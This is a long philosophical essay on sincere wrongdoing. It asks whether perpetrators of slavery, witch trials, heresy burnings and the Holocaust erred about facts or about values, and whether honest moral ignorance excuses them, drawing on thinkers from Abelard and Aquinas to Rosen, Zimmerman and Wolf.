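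All these tests are better for identifying hypocrites than self-deceivers. A self-deceived man will make sacrifices for his cause, and his diary will agree with his speeches. His response to criticism is more revealing but still ambiguous, because people who sincerely think an idea is dangerous may also try to silence it. In 1837 some senators wanted to send the abolitionists' petitions to a committee that would answer them with arguments. Calhoun objected that "the most unquestionable right may be rendered doubtful" once people treat it as open to dispute. He may have feared that slavery could not be defended in an argument, or only that bad arguments against it would persuade other people.

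## Was the error about facts or about values?

Calhoun feared that slavery would start to look doubtful once the Senate debated it. Suppose the debate had gone ahead and changed one slaveholder's mind. He might have learned that black people could master anything white people could, in which case his error had been factual. Or he might have known that all along and come to see that nobody may own another person, whatever that person's abilities, in which case his error had been about values.

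The existence claim is true either way, because a misinformed killer can be as sincere as one with terrible values. But Williams concluded that human beings have horrific *moral* blind spots, and cases of misinformation would not show that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* quotes the philosopher Richard Boyd, who thought that agreement on non-moral questions "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about everyday moral issues. If the same is true of past atrocities, most sincere wrongdoers had tolerable values but were wrong about the facts.

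### Same values, different beliefs

In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that people who seem to disagree about an act are often judging different acts. Ragsdale (2003), in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, gives Duncker's example of lending money at interest, which the Bible condemned as usury and bankers now do routinely. In biblical times people mostly borrowed because they were desperate, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting their need. A modern business borrows to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to get a share. Duncker concluded that the meaning of charging interest had changed, while people still disapproved of exploitation as much as ever.

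Solomon Asch, another psychologist, developed the point in 1952. He argued that anyone who claims two groups differ in their basic values must show that they judge "the identical situation" in opposite ways, and he thought relativists had skipped this step. Ragsdale found some support for Asch in a survey. When he asked people to explain the values they had ranked, those who ranked equality first meant something quite different by it than those who ranked it last.

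But people can disagree about what an act means even when they have the same information. Ragsdale applies Duncker's idea to abortion, where opponents usually say that the fetus is fully human and supporters deny it, though both sides may know the same embryology.

James Rachels gave a clearer case in his textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986). He imagined a poor country whose people will not eat their cows because they believe human souls live on in animals. They agree with everyone else that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, and disagree only about whether a cow could be her.

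C. S. Lewis made a similar argument in *Mere Christianity* (1952). He wrote that the reason we do not execute witches is that we do not believe they exist. If we thought that some of our neighbours had sold themselves to the Devil and were using his powers to kill people, we would agree that they deserved to die. Lewis thought that giving up the belief was an advance in knowledge, but that ending the executions once it was gone took no moral progress. He compared this to a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice in the house, which does not make him humane. Lewis overstated this a little, since some of his readers opposed the death penalty for any crime, and even those who supported it would not have hoisted suspects by the arms to get more names.

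Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, explained the Nazis in much the same way. He found their values detestable but refused to call them mad. He thought false theories had misled them about the facts. Berlin could understand how a man who really believed that Jews were subhumans destroying the only true civilisation came to think that Jews had to be got rid of.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan has tried to explain how such beliefs take hold. People learn most of what they know from others, so they have to decide whom to trust, and a society can teach them to trust the wrong people. His example is eugenics, the early twentieth-century movement that tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Eugenicists appealed to values that their critics shared, such as preventing suffering and protecting future generations. They combined these values with false beliefs, above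 all that poverty, crime and "feeble-mindedness" were simply inherited and spreading fast enough to endanger civilisation. The public accepted these claims from scientists and doctors.

Eugenics is a good example of factual error because many of its supporters were reformers who showed no obvious ill will toward the poor. But someone could have accepted all the bad biology and still refused to sterilise anyone by force. The false beliefs explain why eugenicists saw an emergency, but not why they thought an emergency entitled them to operate on people without their consent.

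### Did the Nazis have a different morality?

The philosopher Lothar Fritze argues that Nazi perpetrators accepted moral norms and felt bound by them (summarised in Bialas and Fritze 2014, *Ideologie und Moral im Nationalsozialismus*). On his account, their most basic norms were largely the same as those that citizens of democracies accept, and they differed mostly in what he calls non-moral beliefs. People use these beliefs as premises when they reason about what to do, although the beliefs are not themselves claims about what anyone ought to do.

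A non-moral belief can affect whom a norm protects. A man who thinks that peoples are naturally unequal and must struggle against each other to survive may conclude that he owes outsiders nothing. Such a belief can also give people a reason to make an exception to a norm, as belief in a threat from "international Jewry" did. Or it can help turn an old norm into a new one, so that a duty to serve the people becomes permission for a dictator to rule them without consulting them.

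Fritze (2019), in *Die Moral der Nationalsozialisten*, grants that there is nothing odd about saying the Nazis had a wrong morality, since anyone who thinks he may kill Jews has a different morality, in the everyday sense, from someone who doesn't. But he objects that the phrase makes people stop thinking too soon. It suggests that people commit crimes only because nobody has taught them the right norms, and that the remedy is to teach everybody. Fritze thinks that Nazis who acted with a good conscience knew the rules but had found an argument that special circumstances allowed what the rules normally forbade.

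Bialas and Fritze (2020), in *Nationalsozialistische Ideologie und Ethik*, describe the historian Michael Wildt's reading of Himmler, which supports this. Wildt thinks that Himmler never rejected the ban on killing. In his view, Himmler knew that his listeners' moral intuitions would not go away, so he justified the murders as a response to an emergency. That would explain why Himmler gave a reason for killing the children, which he would not have needed if he had thought that the ban did not cover Jews at all.

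Other contributors to these two volumes disagree with Fritze. Wolfgang Bialas, who edited both with him, believes that the Nazis built a moral order of their own, in which people had obligations only to members of their own race. This is close to Koonz's account of the Nazi conscience. Rolf Zimmermann thinks that Nazism transformed morality by giving up the idea that everyone has equal rights. The sociologist Gunnar Heinsohn goes further and proposes that Hitler hated the Jews because he blamed them for the belief that human life is sacred, and that he wanted to wipe out this ethic and bring back an older right to kill the weak and the conquered. If he is right, Hitler was opposing a value. But this is a hypothesis about one man, and it would not explain why a policeman at Józefów acted as he did.

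Fritze's work is also problematic as evidence for factual error, because he counts any belief that is not a moral judgement as non-moral, and this category is much wider than beliefs about facts. Among the Nazis' non-moral beliefs he lists the higher worth of the "Nordic race" and the priority of the community over the individual. No empirical evidence could have shown a Nazi that the individual comes first. By this report's definitions, these are value errors or something very close to them. Fritze also lists some Nazi beliefs that he counts as moral, including collective guilt and a right to weigh some people's lives against others'. His conclusion that the Nazis' self-justifications were only partly due to a "different morality" is therefore compatible with their having made many value errors.

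### Would anyone persist with all the facts?

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a test for a Nazi who says that all Jews should die. Hare would show him what looked like conclusive proof that his own parents and his wife's were Jewish. If the Nazi meant what he said, he would have to agree that the state should kill him and his family. Hare thought that hardly anyone would agree, and that most Nazis would discover that they did not accept their own principle. But he saw that a man could ask to be sent to Buchenwald without contradicting himself, and he called such a man a fanatic.

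The fanatic is sincere, but his willingness to die does not by itself prove that he made a value error. A man who falsely believed that he carried a plague might also agree that somebody should shoot him, and his error would be factual. The fanatic is a pure case of value error only if he would persist after learning that there was no conspiracy and no racial threat, because he simply thinks a world without Jews is a better one. Hare did have in mind someone devoted to an ideal of this kind, but his fanatic is an invented example, as is Rosen's slave-owning lord.

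The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for real examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, he thought that most anthropologists had failed to find out whether the peoples they studied differed from them in values or only in beliefs, such as religious ones. So he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi people of the American Southwest. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that they soon died. One informant told him, "Nobody objects to this."

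Brandt tried to trace this attitude to some factual belief. He found that the Hopi did not think that animals felt no pain, or that a bird that died this way would be rewarded in an afterlife. Doris and Stich (2005), in *Empirical Perspectives on Ethics*, add that the Hopi seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. This makes their indifference harder to explain as a factual mistake. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

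In a 1997 book, Moody-Adams used Duncker's own idea to object. She argued that every act has a meaning that belongs to its culture, so Brandt could not be sure that he and the Hopi were judging the same thing when they talked about the birds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if fieldwork cannot show that two peoples disagree about values, it cannot show that they agree either. This seems right, though the fact that nobody objects to something is weak evidence of a considered view, because people may never have thought about it.

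John Doris and Alexandra Plakias drew on work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who found that white men in the American South were more likely than those elsewhere to kill someone in an argument, but not more likely to kill during a robbery. Nisbett and Cohen traced this to a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult or lose his reputation. Many of the South's settlers came from herding regions of Britain, where animals were easy to steal and a reputation for violence deterred thieves.

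In one experiment, the psychologists wrote to hundreds of employers as a 27-year-old job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In others he had stolen cars when his family needed money. They received 112 usable replies. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but no more sympathetic to the thief. One southern employer told the killer that anyone could have been in his situation and invited him to stop by.

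In another experiment, a stranger bumped into some male students in a corridor and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85 per cent in insulted southerners and about 35 per cent in insulted northerners. They rose by about 40 per cent in both southerners and northerners who were not insulted.

It is hard to think of a fact that would settle this difference. Northerners and southerners agree that the man in the bar insulted the applicant and that the applicant killed him. The difference doesn't look like special pleading either, since the employers were making allowances for a stranger from Michigan. A southerner who learned exactly how many deaths the code of honour caused might reject it, or he might decide that honour was worth those deaths.

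Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected that southerners merely disapproved of such violence less strongly, which they did not consider a real moral disagreement. They preferred a study of rural Maya in Chiapas, who judged causing harm to be no worse than letting the same harm happen, whereas urban Maya and Western internet users thought causing it was much worse. Either example is enough to show that people can differ in values and not only in beliefs.

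These differences are far less serious than mass murder, and they don't by themselves show that anyone was wrong. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects Nisbett and Cohen's account of how honour arose, and treats it as a set of rules for competing over prestige. On this view honour is even more unlike liberal morality than Doris and Plakias supposed. Yet its principles are plausible in some settings, which suggests there may be several sound sets of values. If so, the southern employers may not have been wrong. But Williams's list of wrongdoers includes men who stone their wives or daughters to death for honour. A father who does this monstrous thing may be right that his daughter took a lover and that his neighbours will despise him if he lets her live, so he seems to have his facts right.

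### Who counts, what counts and how much

Value errors come in at least three kinds, and the same person can make all of them.

A person can be wrong about whose welfare matters. Himmler cared whether ten thousand Russian women finished an anti-tank ditch but not whether they survived digging it. He had no false belief about what exhaustion does to people. The Hopi children's parents may have made a similar but milder error about whether the welfare of birds matters.

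A person can also be wrong about what matters. A father who kills for honour thinks that his family's reputation can require a death. Some Nazis thought that racial purity had value apart from any good it did for the people of that race.

An error about how much weight something deserves is the easiest to overlook, because someone who makes it can agree with his critics about everything else. Rosen's American father of 1952 loved his daughters and wanted them to be happy, but he gave their education less weight than his sons'. Patrick Henry kept slaves because it would be inconvenient to live without them, which would be another example if he had believed that this justified him. Aquinas gave eternal life so much weight that nothing on earth could match it.

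Corrections that work for one kind of value error may not work for another. A man who thinks foreigners do not count might change his mind after living among them, but familiarity may not correct the values of a father who kills his daughter for honour, because he has lived with her all her life.

### Correcting one error at a time

To find out which kind of error led someone to do wrong, we can ask whether he would stop if he learned all the relevant facts but kept his values. We can then ask whether he would stop if he had decent values but kept his false beliefs.

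If correcting the wrongdoer's factual beliefs would stop him but correcting his values would not, his error was factual. If only correcting his values would stop him, his error was about values. If either correction would stop him, he needed both errors to go wrong. If neither would stop him by itself, each error was enough to lead him wrong, and only correcting both could save his victims. Correcting the factual beliefs of Rosen's slave-owning lord would not stop him, because he has no false ones.

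The test resembles one that philosophers use for disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in the best conditions for thinking about it that people could hope for. But those conditions usually include freedom from bias and self-interest as well as full information. A test for factual error has to leave the person's biases in place, or it will attribute to corrected facts a change of mind that came from removing the biases.

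The table applies the test to four beliefs that people used to justify slavery, conquest or killing. The answers are judgements about what people would probably have done.

| Case | Main false belief | If they learned only the facts | If they had only better values | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural slavery | Some peoples cannot govern themselves by reason | Some would stop, but many owners never needed the theory | They would stop, since dull people also have a right to freedom | Mostly value |
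| Burning heretics | Heresy spreads and sends souls to hell | Aquinas would lose his main reason | Most would stop, if they thought it wrong to kill one person for the good of others' souls | Both |
| Witch trials | Some people use the Devil's power to kill | The Salem jurors regretted the verdicts once they doubted the evidence | Trials would go on, probably without torture | Mostly factual |
| Supposed Jewish conspiracy | Jews everywhere are plotting to destroy Germany | Some believers in the propaganda would stop, but racial fanatics would not | They might lock up supposed plotters, but would not kill children | Often both |

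Las Casas applied the second half of the test to natural slavery when he said that even if the Indians had been dull, cleverer people would have had no right to subdue them. Sepúlveda would probably not have given way if he had lost the argument about their intelligence, because he had three other grounds for war. American slavery also suggests that correcting a factual error would not always have been enough. Jefferson's older colleagues thought slaves were property like horses, but Henry kept slaves without any theory about their nature.

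Of the historical cases, the witch trials come closest to an experiment on this question. After Salazar's report, the Spanish Inquisition almost stopped executing witches but went on punishing heretics. The inquisitors' values had apparently not changed, so better information seems to have been enough to protect people accused of witchcraft, though it did not help the Inquisition's other victims.

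The belief in a Jewish conspiracy is the hardest case. The policeman who told investigators that he had believed all Jews were criminals might have refused to shoot if he had known better. But even if a group of Jewish leaders really had been plotting against Germany, a decent man who believed this might have wanted to arrest the plotters. He would not have thought that it entitled him to shoot the old people and babies of Józefów. Himmler's reason for killing the children combined a factual error, the prediction that they would grow up to take revenge, with a willingness to kill a child for what he might do one day. Most people who made the same prediction would still not kill the child.

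Fritze could answer that ordinary morality permits more than this suggests. His list of people who may feel justified in killing the innocent includes priests who performed human sacrifice and democratic politicians who ordered the bombing of cities, knowing that civilians would die. Many people with respectable values have defended such bombing as necessary in war. Perhaps, then, the Nazis differed from them mainly in believing in an emergency that did not exist.

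This is a serious objection, and it shows that false beliefs about danger can lead decent people to do great harm. But such beliefs do not explain the whole genocide. Those who defend bombing a city usually say that it will help to end a war, and they expect it to stop when the enemy surrenders. The Jews of Józefów had no way to surrender. The guards on the march from Helmbrechts were killing exhausted women in the last weeks of a lost war, when nobody could have thought that killing them would save Germany. Some of the killers must have been mistaken about what they were entitled to do, unless they did not care.

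### Where the test breaks down

The test assumes that facts and values can be separated, but religious beliefs often combine them. Brandt counted religious beliefs among the non-moral beliefs that an anthropologist should check, and some do look like claims about how the world is. If hell does not exist, Aquinas was wrong about where heresy leads. But if Las Casas was right, the Aztec priests also believed that human beings owe God everything, which is a claim about duty. Williams's first antisemite thinks that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, which is a moral claim too. He assumes that a crime took place, which a historian might dispute, and that guilt passes to every later generation, which historical evidence could not disprove.

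For many believers, what God wants decides what is right. If someone convinced them that God did not want heretics burned, their beliefs about God and their values would change together. Whoever applies the test also has to decide which religious beliefs are false, so Calvin and Servetus would have filled in the row on heresy differently.

Words such as "inferior", "barbarian" and "subhuman" raise a similar problem because they are what philosophers call "thick" terms, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling a people inferior may mean that they do worse at some task, which an observer could check, or that their interests matter less, which an observer could not check. Slaveholders moved from the first meaning to the second without noticing, and so did the writers who told Germans about subhumans. This weakens Berlin's explanation, because a Nazi who believed that Jews were subhuman was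 wrong about their biology but was also making a judgment about how they should be treated.

The Stanford entry on moral psychology points out that thick terms do not help people who want to blame everything on factual error, since they too need to separate the facts from the values. The best one can do is break the claim into parts. "The Indians cannot govern themselves" was false, as anyone who had seen the cities of Mexico could tell. Sepúlveda also needed the separate claim that people who cannot govern themselves may be conquered by those who can.

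The test is also unreliable when a person's values led him to accept the false beliefs. A bishop may believe in witches, and a planter in happy slaves, partly because the belief benefits him. Prejudice can also lead a person to false beliefs, even when he gains nothing from them. Ragsdale describes how a prejudiced person always interprets what someone does in terms of that person's race or religion. He sees kindness from someone he despises as cunning. If a teacher corrects one of his false beliefs but his prejudice remains, he will soon form another false belief.

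The reception of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* supports this. The document, supposedly the minutes of a Jewish plot to rule the world, was popular with antisemites after the First World War. In August 1921 *The Times* of London showed that its author had copied much of it from a French political satire. Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that a newspaper's insistence that the *Protocols* were forged was the best proof that they were genuine. Joseph Goebbels, the future propaganda minister, accepted the correction but was unmoved by it. He wrote in his diary in 1924 that he believed in the inner truth of the *Protocols* but not in their factual truth.

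Factual errors can also lead to errors about values. A child who hears from every teacher that some people are dirty and dangerous will probably come to dislike them, and may still dislike them after learning that the claim is false. Buchanan's work suggests that this is common. If so, better information would be most useful early, before people form attitudes based on the false beliefs.

### Would better information have been enough?

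Correcting the false beliefs would probably have been enough to save the victims of the Salem court. Among slaves and most of the Jews of Europe, it would have saved some people, but others would still have faced owners and killers who did not need those beliefs. Factual errors usually explain why sincere wrongdoers thought they faced a danger or were doing good, but value errors are more often needed to explain the means they were prepared to use. Williams is therefore justified in speaking of moral blind spots, though misinformation accounts for more of the history than his phrase suggests.

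Evidence that some of these errors were purely about values can also be used against moral realism, which Williams's argument assumes. Doris and his colleagues collected their evidence for that purpose. If well-informed and clear-headed people still disagreed about honour, it would be harder to believe that one side was right. So the better the evidence that a wrongdoer had every fact right, the more a relativist can ask in what sense he was wrong. Realists can reply that some forms of realism do not require everyone to end up agreeing, and that people who know the facts can still go wrong through self-interest or lack of imagination. Few readers will give up the view that the Holocaust was objectively wrong because of a survey of southern employers.

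Fritze concludes that Nazis with a good conscience failed above all in their cognitive duties, because they relied on untenable beliefs that they could have recognised as such. Their error was partly about facts, since the beliefs were wrong. But they also acted as if a rumour were a good enough reason to kill somebody, which is a mistake about how much another person's life matters. People check more carefully when they care about the answer, and Salazar checked carefully in the Basque witch cases, while the Salem court did not.

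## Is it still wrongdoing, and are they to blame, if they thought it right?

The Salem court is fairly easy to fault, because it could have checked its evidence more carefully. Lucas Martínez Vegazo, who swore in his will that the conquest of Peru had seemed just to him, is a harder case. There are reasons to doubt him, but if he was telling the truth, some philosophers would say he did nothing wrong. If they are right about him and about every sincere inquisitor and Nazi, the existence claim is false, because it requires people who were both sincere and in the wrong. Others would say he did wrong but does not deserve blame, which is consistent with the existence claim.

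### Relativism

In one popular argument, relativists claim that "right" means "right for a given society" and conclude that it is wrong to judge other societies. The English philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that the argument contradicts itself, because the "wrong" in its conclusion is supposed to apply to everyone. A more careful relativist claims only that whatever a society approves is right for that society.

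Even a relativist could not clearly acquit Martínez Vegazo. Spanish society included both the king's lawyers and the friars who preached against the settlers, and the relativist would have to decide whose approval counts. A relativist would also struggle to excuse the Nazi genocide, which the regime hid from the German public, partly because Hitler expected Germans to dislike it. If German moral standards in 1943 still forbade shooting children, the killers broke the standards of their own society, however sincere they were.

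Relativism of this kind also implies that people who conscientiously defy their neighbours are sincere wrongdoers, as the abolitionists would have been in Calhoun's South Carolina. To rule out sincere wrongdoing altogether, a relativist has to make each person's own convictions the standard. But then, if Samuel Sewall believed in the Salem verdicts when he gave them, he was mistaken when he confessed that he had done wrong.

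The American philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a subtler relativism in a 1975 article, which appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). He thinks morality arises when people tacitly agree on how to treat one another. A dog may be big for a chihuahua but small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply big. In the same way, an act may be wrong relative to one agreement but not another.

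Gilbert Harman applies this only to what he calls inner judgments, which are judgments that someone ought not to have done something, or that it was wrong *of him* to do it. On his analysis, these judgments relate a person, an act, the relevant considerations, and motives that the person normally shares with whoever is judging him. He imagines a hit man whose employers have taught him since childhood to respect only their "family". An argument against murdering a bank manager would merely amuse him. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him, but Harman thinks we misuse language if we say he ought not to do it.

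Harman says the same about Hitler. He thinks it sounds oddly weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, because Hitler seems to have been "beyond the motivational reach of the relevant moral considerations", as Lomasky quotes him in *Harman's Moral Relativism*. The size of the crime doesn't explain this. Suppose an admirer thinks Stalin ordered millions of deaths with great anguish, to prevent something worse. We could sensibly answer that Stalin still ought not to have done it.

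This threatens the existence claim much less than it first appears to. Gilbert Harman grants that Hitler was evil and that what he did was wrong, and he does not deny that some moralities may be objectively better than others. The existence claim depends only on the judgment that the act was wrong. Sincere wrongdoers also tend to resemble the admirer's Stalin more than the hit man. Martínez Vegazo defended his war as just, so he shared enough with his critics for them to tell him he ought not to have fought it.

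Lomasky doubts that even the hit man's case involves a misuse of language. If someone told the hit man that he *ought* to kill the bank manager, he would understand and agree, so the statement that he ought not to must make sense too. Saying it to him is pointless because he will not listen, but it can still be true. This seems right. A man with brain damage that left him unable to respond to any moral reason would be different, since neither statement would make sense about him.

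Bernard Williams limited his relativism to the distant past. He thought we should call a way of life good or bad only if we could really adopt it. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so he considered moral verdicts on them inappropriate, though he made an exception for judging whether a society was just. Miranda Fricker objects in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* that nobody today could sincerely live as a Victorian either, yet he was willing to judge the Victorians. She also sees no reason why our ability to adopt a way of life should decide whether we may judge it. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, thinks a better reading of Williams can meet her criticisms. Either way, Williams's view implies that we should withhold judgment on the crusaders, not approve of them, and it doesn't cover the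 Nazis because they are too recent.

Evan Williams assumes without argument that relativism is false. The best support for his assumption is that a consistent relativist has to say that the sincere Nazi did nothing wrong, and most people are more confident that this is false than they are in any theory of what morality is.

### Does what we ought to do depend on our evidence?

A philosopher can believe in objective moral facts and still hold that an honest mistake is not wrongdoing. Michael Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) argues that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence available to her. He relies on an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor complaint. One drug will partly cure him. Of the other two, one will cure him completely and one will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

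Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −10,000. Either of the two uncertain drugs has an expected value of half of 100 plus half of −10,000, or −4,950. The safe drug is worth 90. She clearly ought to give the safe drug, although she knows that one of the others would be better. Zimmerman concludes that the right act is the one that is best in light of the evidence, even if another would turn out better. He counts evidence about what is valuable as well as about ordinary facts.

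He does not think believing an act right makes it right. If the Salem jurors' evidence was too weak to justify hanging anyone, they did wrong on his view, whatever they believed. But a witch-trial judge of 1600 who had read the learned books and heard dozens of confessions might have done nothing wrong. Martínez Vegazo's evidence was mixed, since the king's lawyers and the friars disagreed, and he could see for himself what the war did to people.

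Zimmerman's view makes it harder to find historical examples that support the existence claim. A clear example requires someone who did not deceive himself, and the most convincing way to show this is to show that his evidence supported his belief. But if his evidence also supported what he did, then on Zimmerman's view he did no wrong. The only sincere wrongdoers left are people who honestly misjudged their evidence, through carelessness or poor reasoning. There have surely been many of these, so the existence claim still holds, but some of its most sympathetic examples no longer count.

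Evan Williams cites Zimmerman as defending the view that innocent mistakes are always excused. An excused wrong is still a wrong, so the word "excused" blurs the difference between doing no wrong and doing wrong without being to blame. Williams answers that, whatever we call the sincere Nazi's mistake, we should face the danger of living such a life "with trepidation, not equanimity". Zimmerman could agree, since a careful driver dreads killing a child who runs into the road, even though he would have done nothing wrong if it happened.

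A better reply is that people who ask what they ought to do want an answer that fits the facts, not just their present evidence. A settler on Hispaniola who wondered whether he ought to free his labourers wanted to know whether he was entitled to keep them. He was not, even before any friar told him so. Many philosophers therefore use "wrong" in two senses, one relative to the facts and one relative to the evidence. The claim that some sincere people have committed great wrongs is true in the first sense, even if a particular wrongdoer acted reasonably given his evidence.

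### The erring conscience

Christian thinkers had argued about honest mistakes for centuries, and their hardest case was the crucifixion. Peter Abelard discussed it in his *Ethics* in the late 1130s. He defined sin as consenting to what one believes one should not do, because such consent shows contempt for God. He concluded that people who crucified Christ in the belief that they were serving God showed no such contempt, and so did not sin in the strict sense. He added that they would have sinned more gravely if they had spared Christ against their consciences.

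Abelard held that those who crucified Christ in ignorance had not sinned, but he did not say that they acted well. In his view, an intention is good only if the act actually pleases God, not if it merely seems to. One objection was that Christ prayed for his killers' forgiveness, which they would not have needed if they had not sinned. Abelard answered that God can have reason to punish even people who are not at fault, so that others learn the deed was bad, and that Christ was asking God not to punish them. In about 1140 a church council at Sens condemned the teaching that they had not sinned.

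Las Casas took the idea that a mistaken conscience binds from Thomas Aquinas, who held that even someone convinced that believing in Christ is evil would sin by believing. But Aquinas denied that obeying a mistaken conscience is always innocent. A man who sleeps with a woman he honestly takes for his wife is excused, but one who thinks he should commit adultery is not, because he has a duty to know God's law. Aquinas added that the second man does not have to sin either way, because he can correct his mistake.

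Aquinas excused some factual errors but not errors about basic moral law. In judging those who crucified Christ, he accused the Jewish leaders of affected ignorance, which excused nothing, but thought ignorance lessened the guilt of the ordinary people. He found the Romans more excusable still, because they had never had the Law.

Abelard would judge Martínez Vegazo much more leniently than Aquinas would. Martínez Vegazo thought that a Christian king could make war on the people of Peru as he might on Turks and Moors, though he did not think they were invaders. For Aquinas, if this was an error about a law he had a duty to know, his good faith was no defence. Las Casas excused human sacrifice by arguing that ordinary Mexicans could not have been expected to know better, which is much harder to say of a baptised Spaniard.

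Pierre Bayle gave conscience more authority than either of them. He was a French Protestant in exile, and his brother had died in a French prison in 1685 after refusing to convert. In his *Philosophical Commentary*, which began to appear the next year, he argued that people can obey God only by following their consciences. He concluded that a mistaken conscience has the same rights as a correct one, and that no church may force a heretic to act against his conscience.

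Bayle's critics pointed out at once that some persecutors believe God commands them to persecute. If a mistaken conscience has the same rights as a correct one, these persecutors seem to have as much right to burn heretics as heretics have to hold their beliefs. Bayle admitted that such a persecutor would sin by disobeying his conscience, but denied that obeying it made him innocent. He thought the remedy was to argue the persecutor out of his error. He also said that rulers should restrain people who harm others, even when they act on conscience.

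That last answer is the most convincing, but it limits Bayle's principle. A right to follow one's conscience can protect a man's own worship without giving him any claim over another man's life. On this view, someone who burns his neighbour out of conviction is sincere but still does wrong, so Bayle's persecutor is an example of the existence claim rather than an objection to it.

### Rosen's regress

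Modern philosophers who excuse the sincere wrongdoer usually accept that he did wrong. Gideon Rosen, who invented the Sumerian slave-owning lord, extended the excuse of ignorance from facts to moral principles in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). He later used this idea to argue that blame is deserved far less often than we think. Elizabeth Harman sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

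1. Someone who does wrong either knows at the time that he has most reason to act differently or does not know it.
2. If he does not know, he is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
3. He is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure to take reasonable care, such as not asking a question or not stopping to think, and he is to blame for that failure.
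4. He committed that earlier failure either knowingly or in ignorance. If it was in ignorance, steps 2 and 3 apply to it too.
5. So he is to blame only if, somewhere in his past, he knowingly did what he should not have done.

In his 1999 notes, Rosen illustrates the limits of reasonable care with Ed, who wanders onto private land that has no signs. Somebody has put a map of the property lines in his backpack without telling him. Ed could very easily learn that he is trespassing, but he has no reason to look, so he is blameless. Blame depends on whether he did what an ordinarily prudent person would do, not on whether he could have found out.

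Rosen treats moral ignorance in the same way. He supposes that President Truman was wrong to bomb Hiroshima, but decided to do it after weighing the moral considerations as carefully as the decision required. If so, Truman committed a terrible wrong blamelessly. Rosen thinks that when Truman realises this, he should feel something closer to the careful driver's misery than to guilt.

The excuse covers much more than honest mistakes. Rosen imagines Bonnie, who elbows a parent with two children into the gutter and takes their cab. She knows she has no right to it but doesn't care. A virus has rewired her brain so that she no longer thinks other people matter much, and she has considered the arguments against this view and found them weak. Rosen says she doesn't know how much weight other people's rights have, and isn't at fault for not knowing. He then suggests that the ordinary causes of bad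 character resemble the virus. If he is right, even the indifferent killer may be blameless.

Rosen would excuse Martínez Vegazo unless he had at some point knowingly avoided the truth, for instance by staying away from a friar because he expected him to call the war unjust. But Rosen assumes that people can do great wrongs without knowing it, so anyone who uses his argument to defend the conquerors has already accepted the existence claim.

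The argument has weak points. Elizabeth Harman, developing an objection by Alexander Guerrero, imagines a woman who spoons a powder into a man's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. She does not know that she is poisoning him, but she is obviously to blame. So ignorance excuses people at most when they hold a false belief, not when they are merely unsure. It therefore does not excuse the Spanish monarchs, who knew their wars might be wrong.

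William FitzPatrick argues that blame doesn't require a knowing fault. He describes a ruthless businessman, Mr. Potter, who wrongly concludes that his methods are merely aggressive. Potter may have reasoned badly out of arrogance or laziness without ever noticing. FitzPatrick believes we can still blame him, since we could reasonably expect him to do better. Rosen would reply that an arrogant man sincerely believes the other side isn't worth hearing, so his arrogance is one more case of ignorance. Neither philosopher has an argument that should persuade the other.

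### JoJo, the dictator's son

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), the philosopher Susan Wolf offers a different excuse. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He accompanies his father every day, learns to admire him, and grows up to imprison, torture and kill people on a whim. Nobody forces him, and on reflection he wholeheartedly wants to be this sort of person. Some philosophers hold that we are responsible for whatever comes from our deepest values, as JoJo's acts do.

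Wolf nevertheless doubts that JoJo is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She adds sanity as a condition of responsibility, meaning the ability to know right from wrong and to see the world as it is. She thinks Nazis and slaveholders did not fully meet this condition either, because they could not help having the mistaken values their societies gave them.

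Other people do not find JoJo as innocent as Susan Wolf does. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) gave each of three versions of the story to thirty students, who rated his blameworthiness from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 when the story did not mention his upbringing, and 4.77 when it said that his father had raised him in a country cut off from the world. In the third version he also spent a year abroad, where he saw rulers treat their subjects with respect. The average was then 4.93, not significantly different from the second.

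So a bad upbringing reduced the blame but did not come close to removing it. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people blame a wrongdoer less the harder it would have been for him to see the truth. But a year abroad made oddly little difference. Wolf could take this to show that the students thought JoJo incapable of learning, but the groups were small, and a survey of students is poor evidence of what anyone deserves.

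Few historical wrongdoers grew up as JoJo did. The policemen of Battalion 101 came of age before Hitler took power, and Himmler grew up in a devout Catholic family. Edward Coles had the upbringing of a Virginia slaveholder but freed his slaves. Martínez Vegazo learned as a boy that war against infidels was honourable, but he also learned the commandments against killing and stealing. Wolf's excuse fits him only if his upbringing left him unable to see that those commandments applied to the people of Peru, and other Spaniards with similar upbringings saw that they did.

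### Why false moral beliefs may not excuse

Elizabeth Harman thinks that Rosen draws the wrong lesson from the woman who mistakes cyanide for sugar. The woman is blameless because she does not know that she is poisoning anyone. The slaveholder knows that he is holding people against their will and making them work. That knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy, even if he does not know that what he is doing is wrong.

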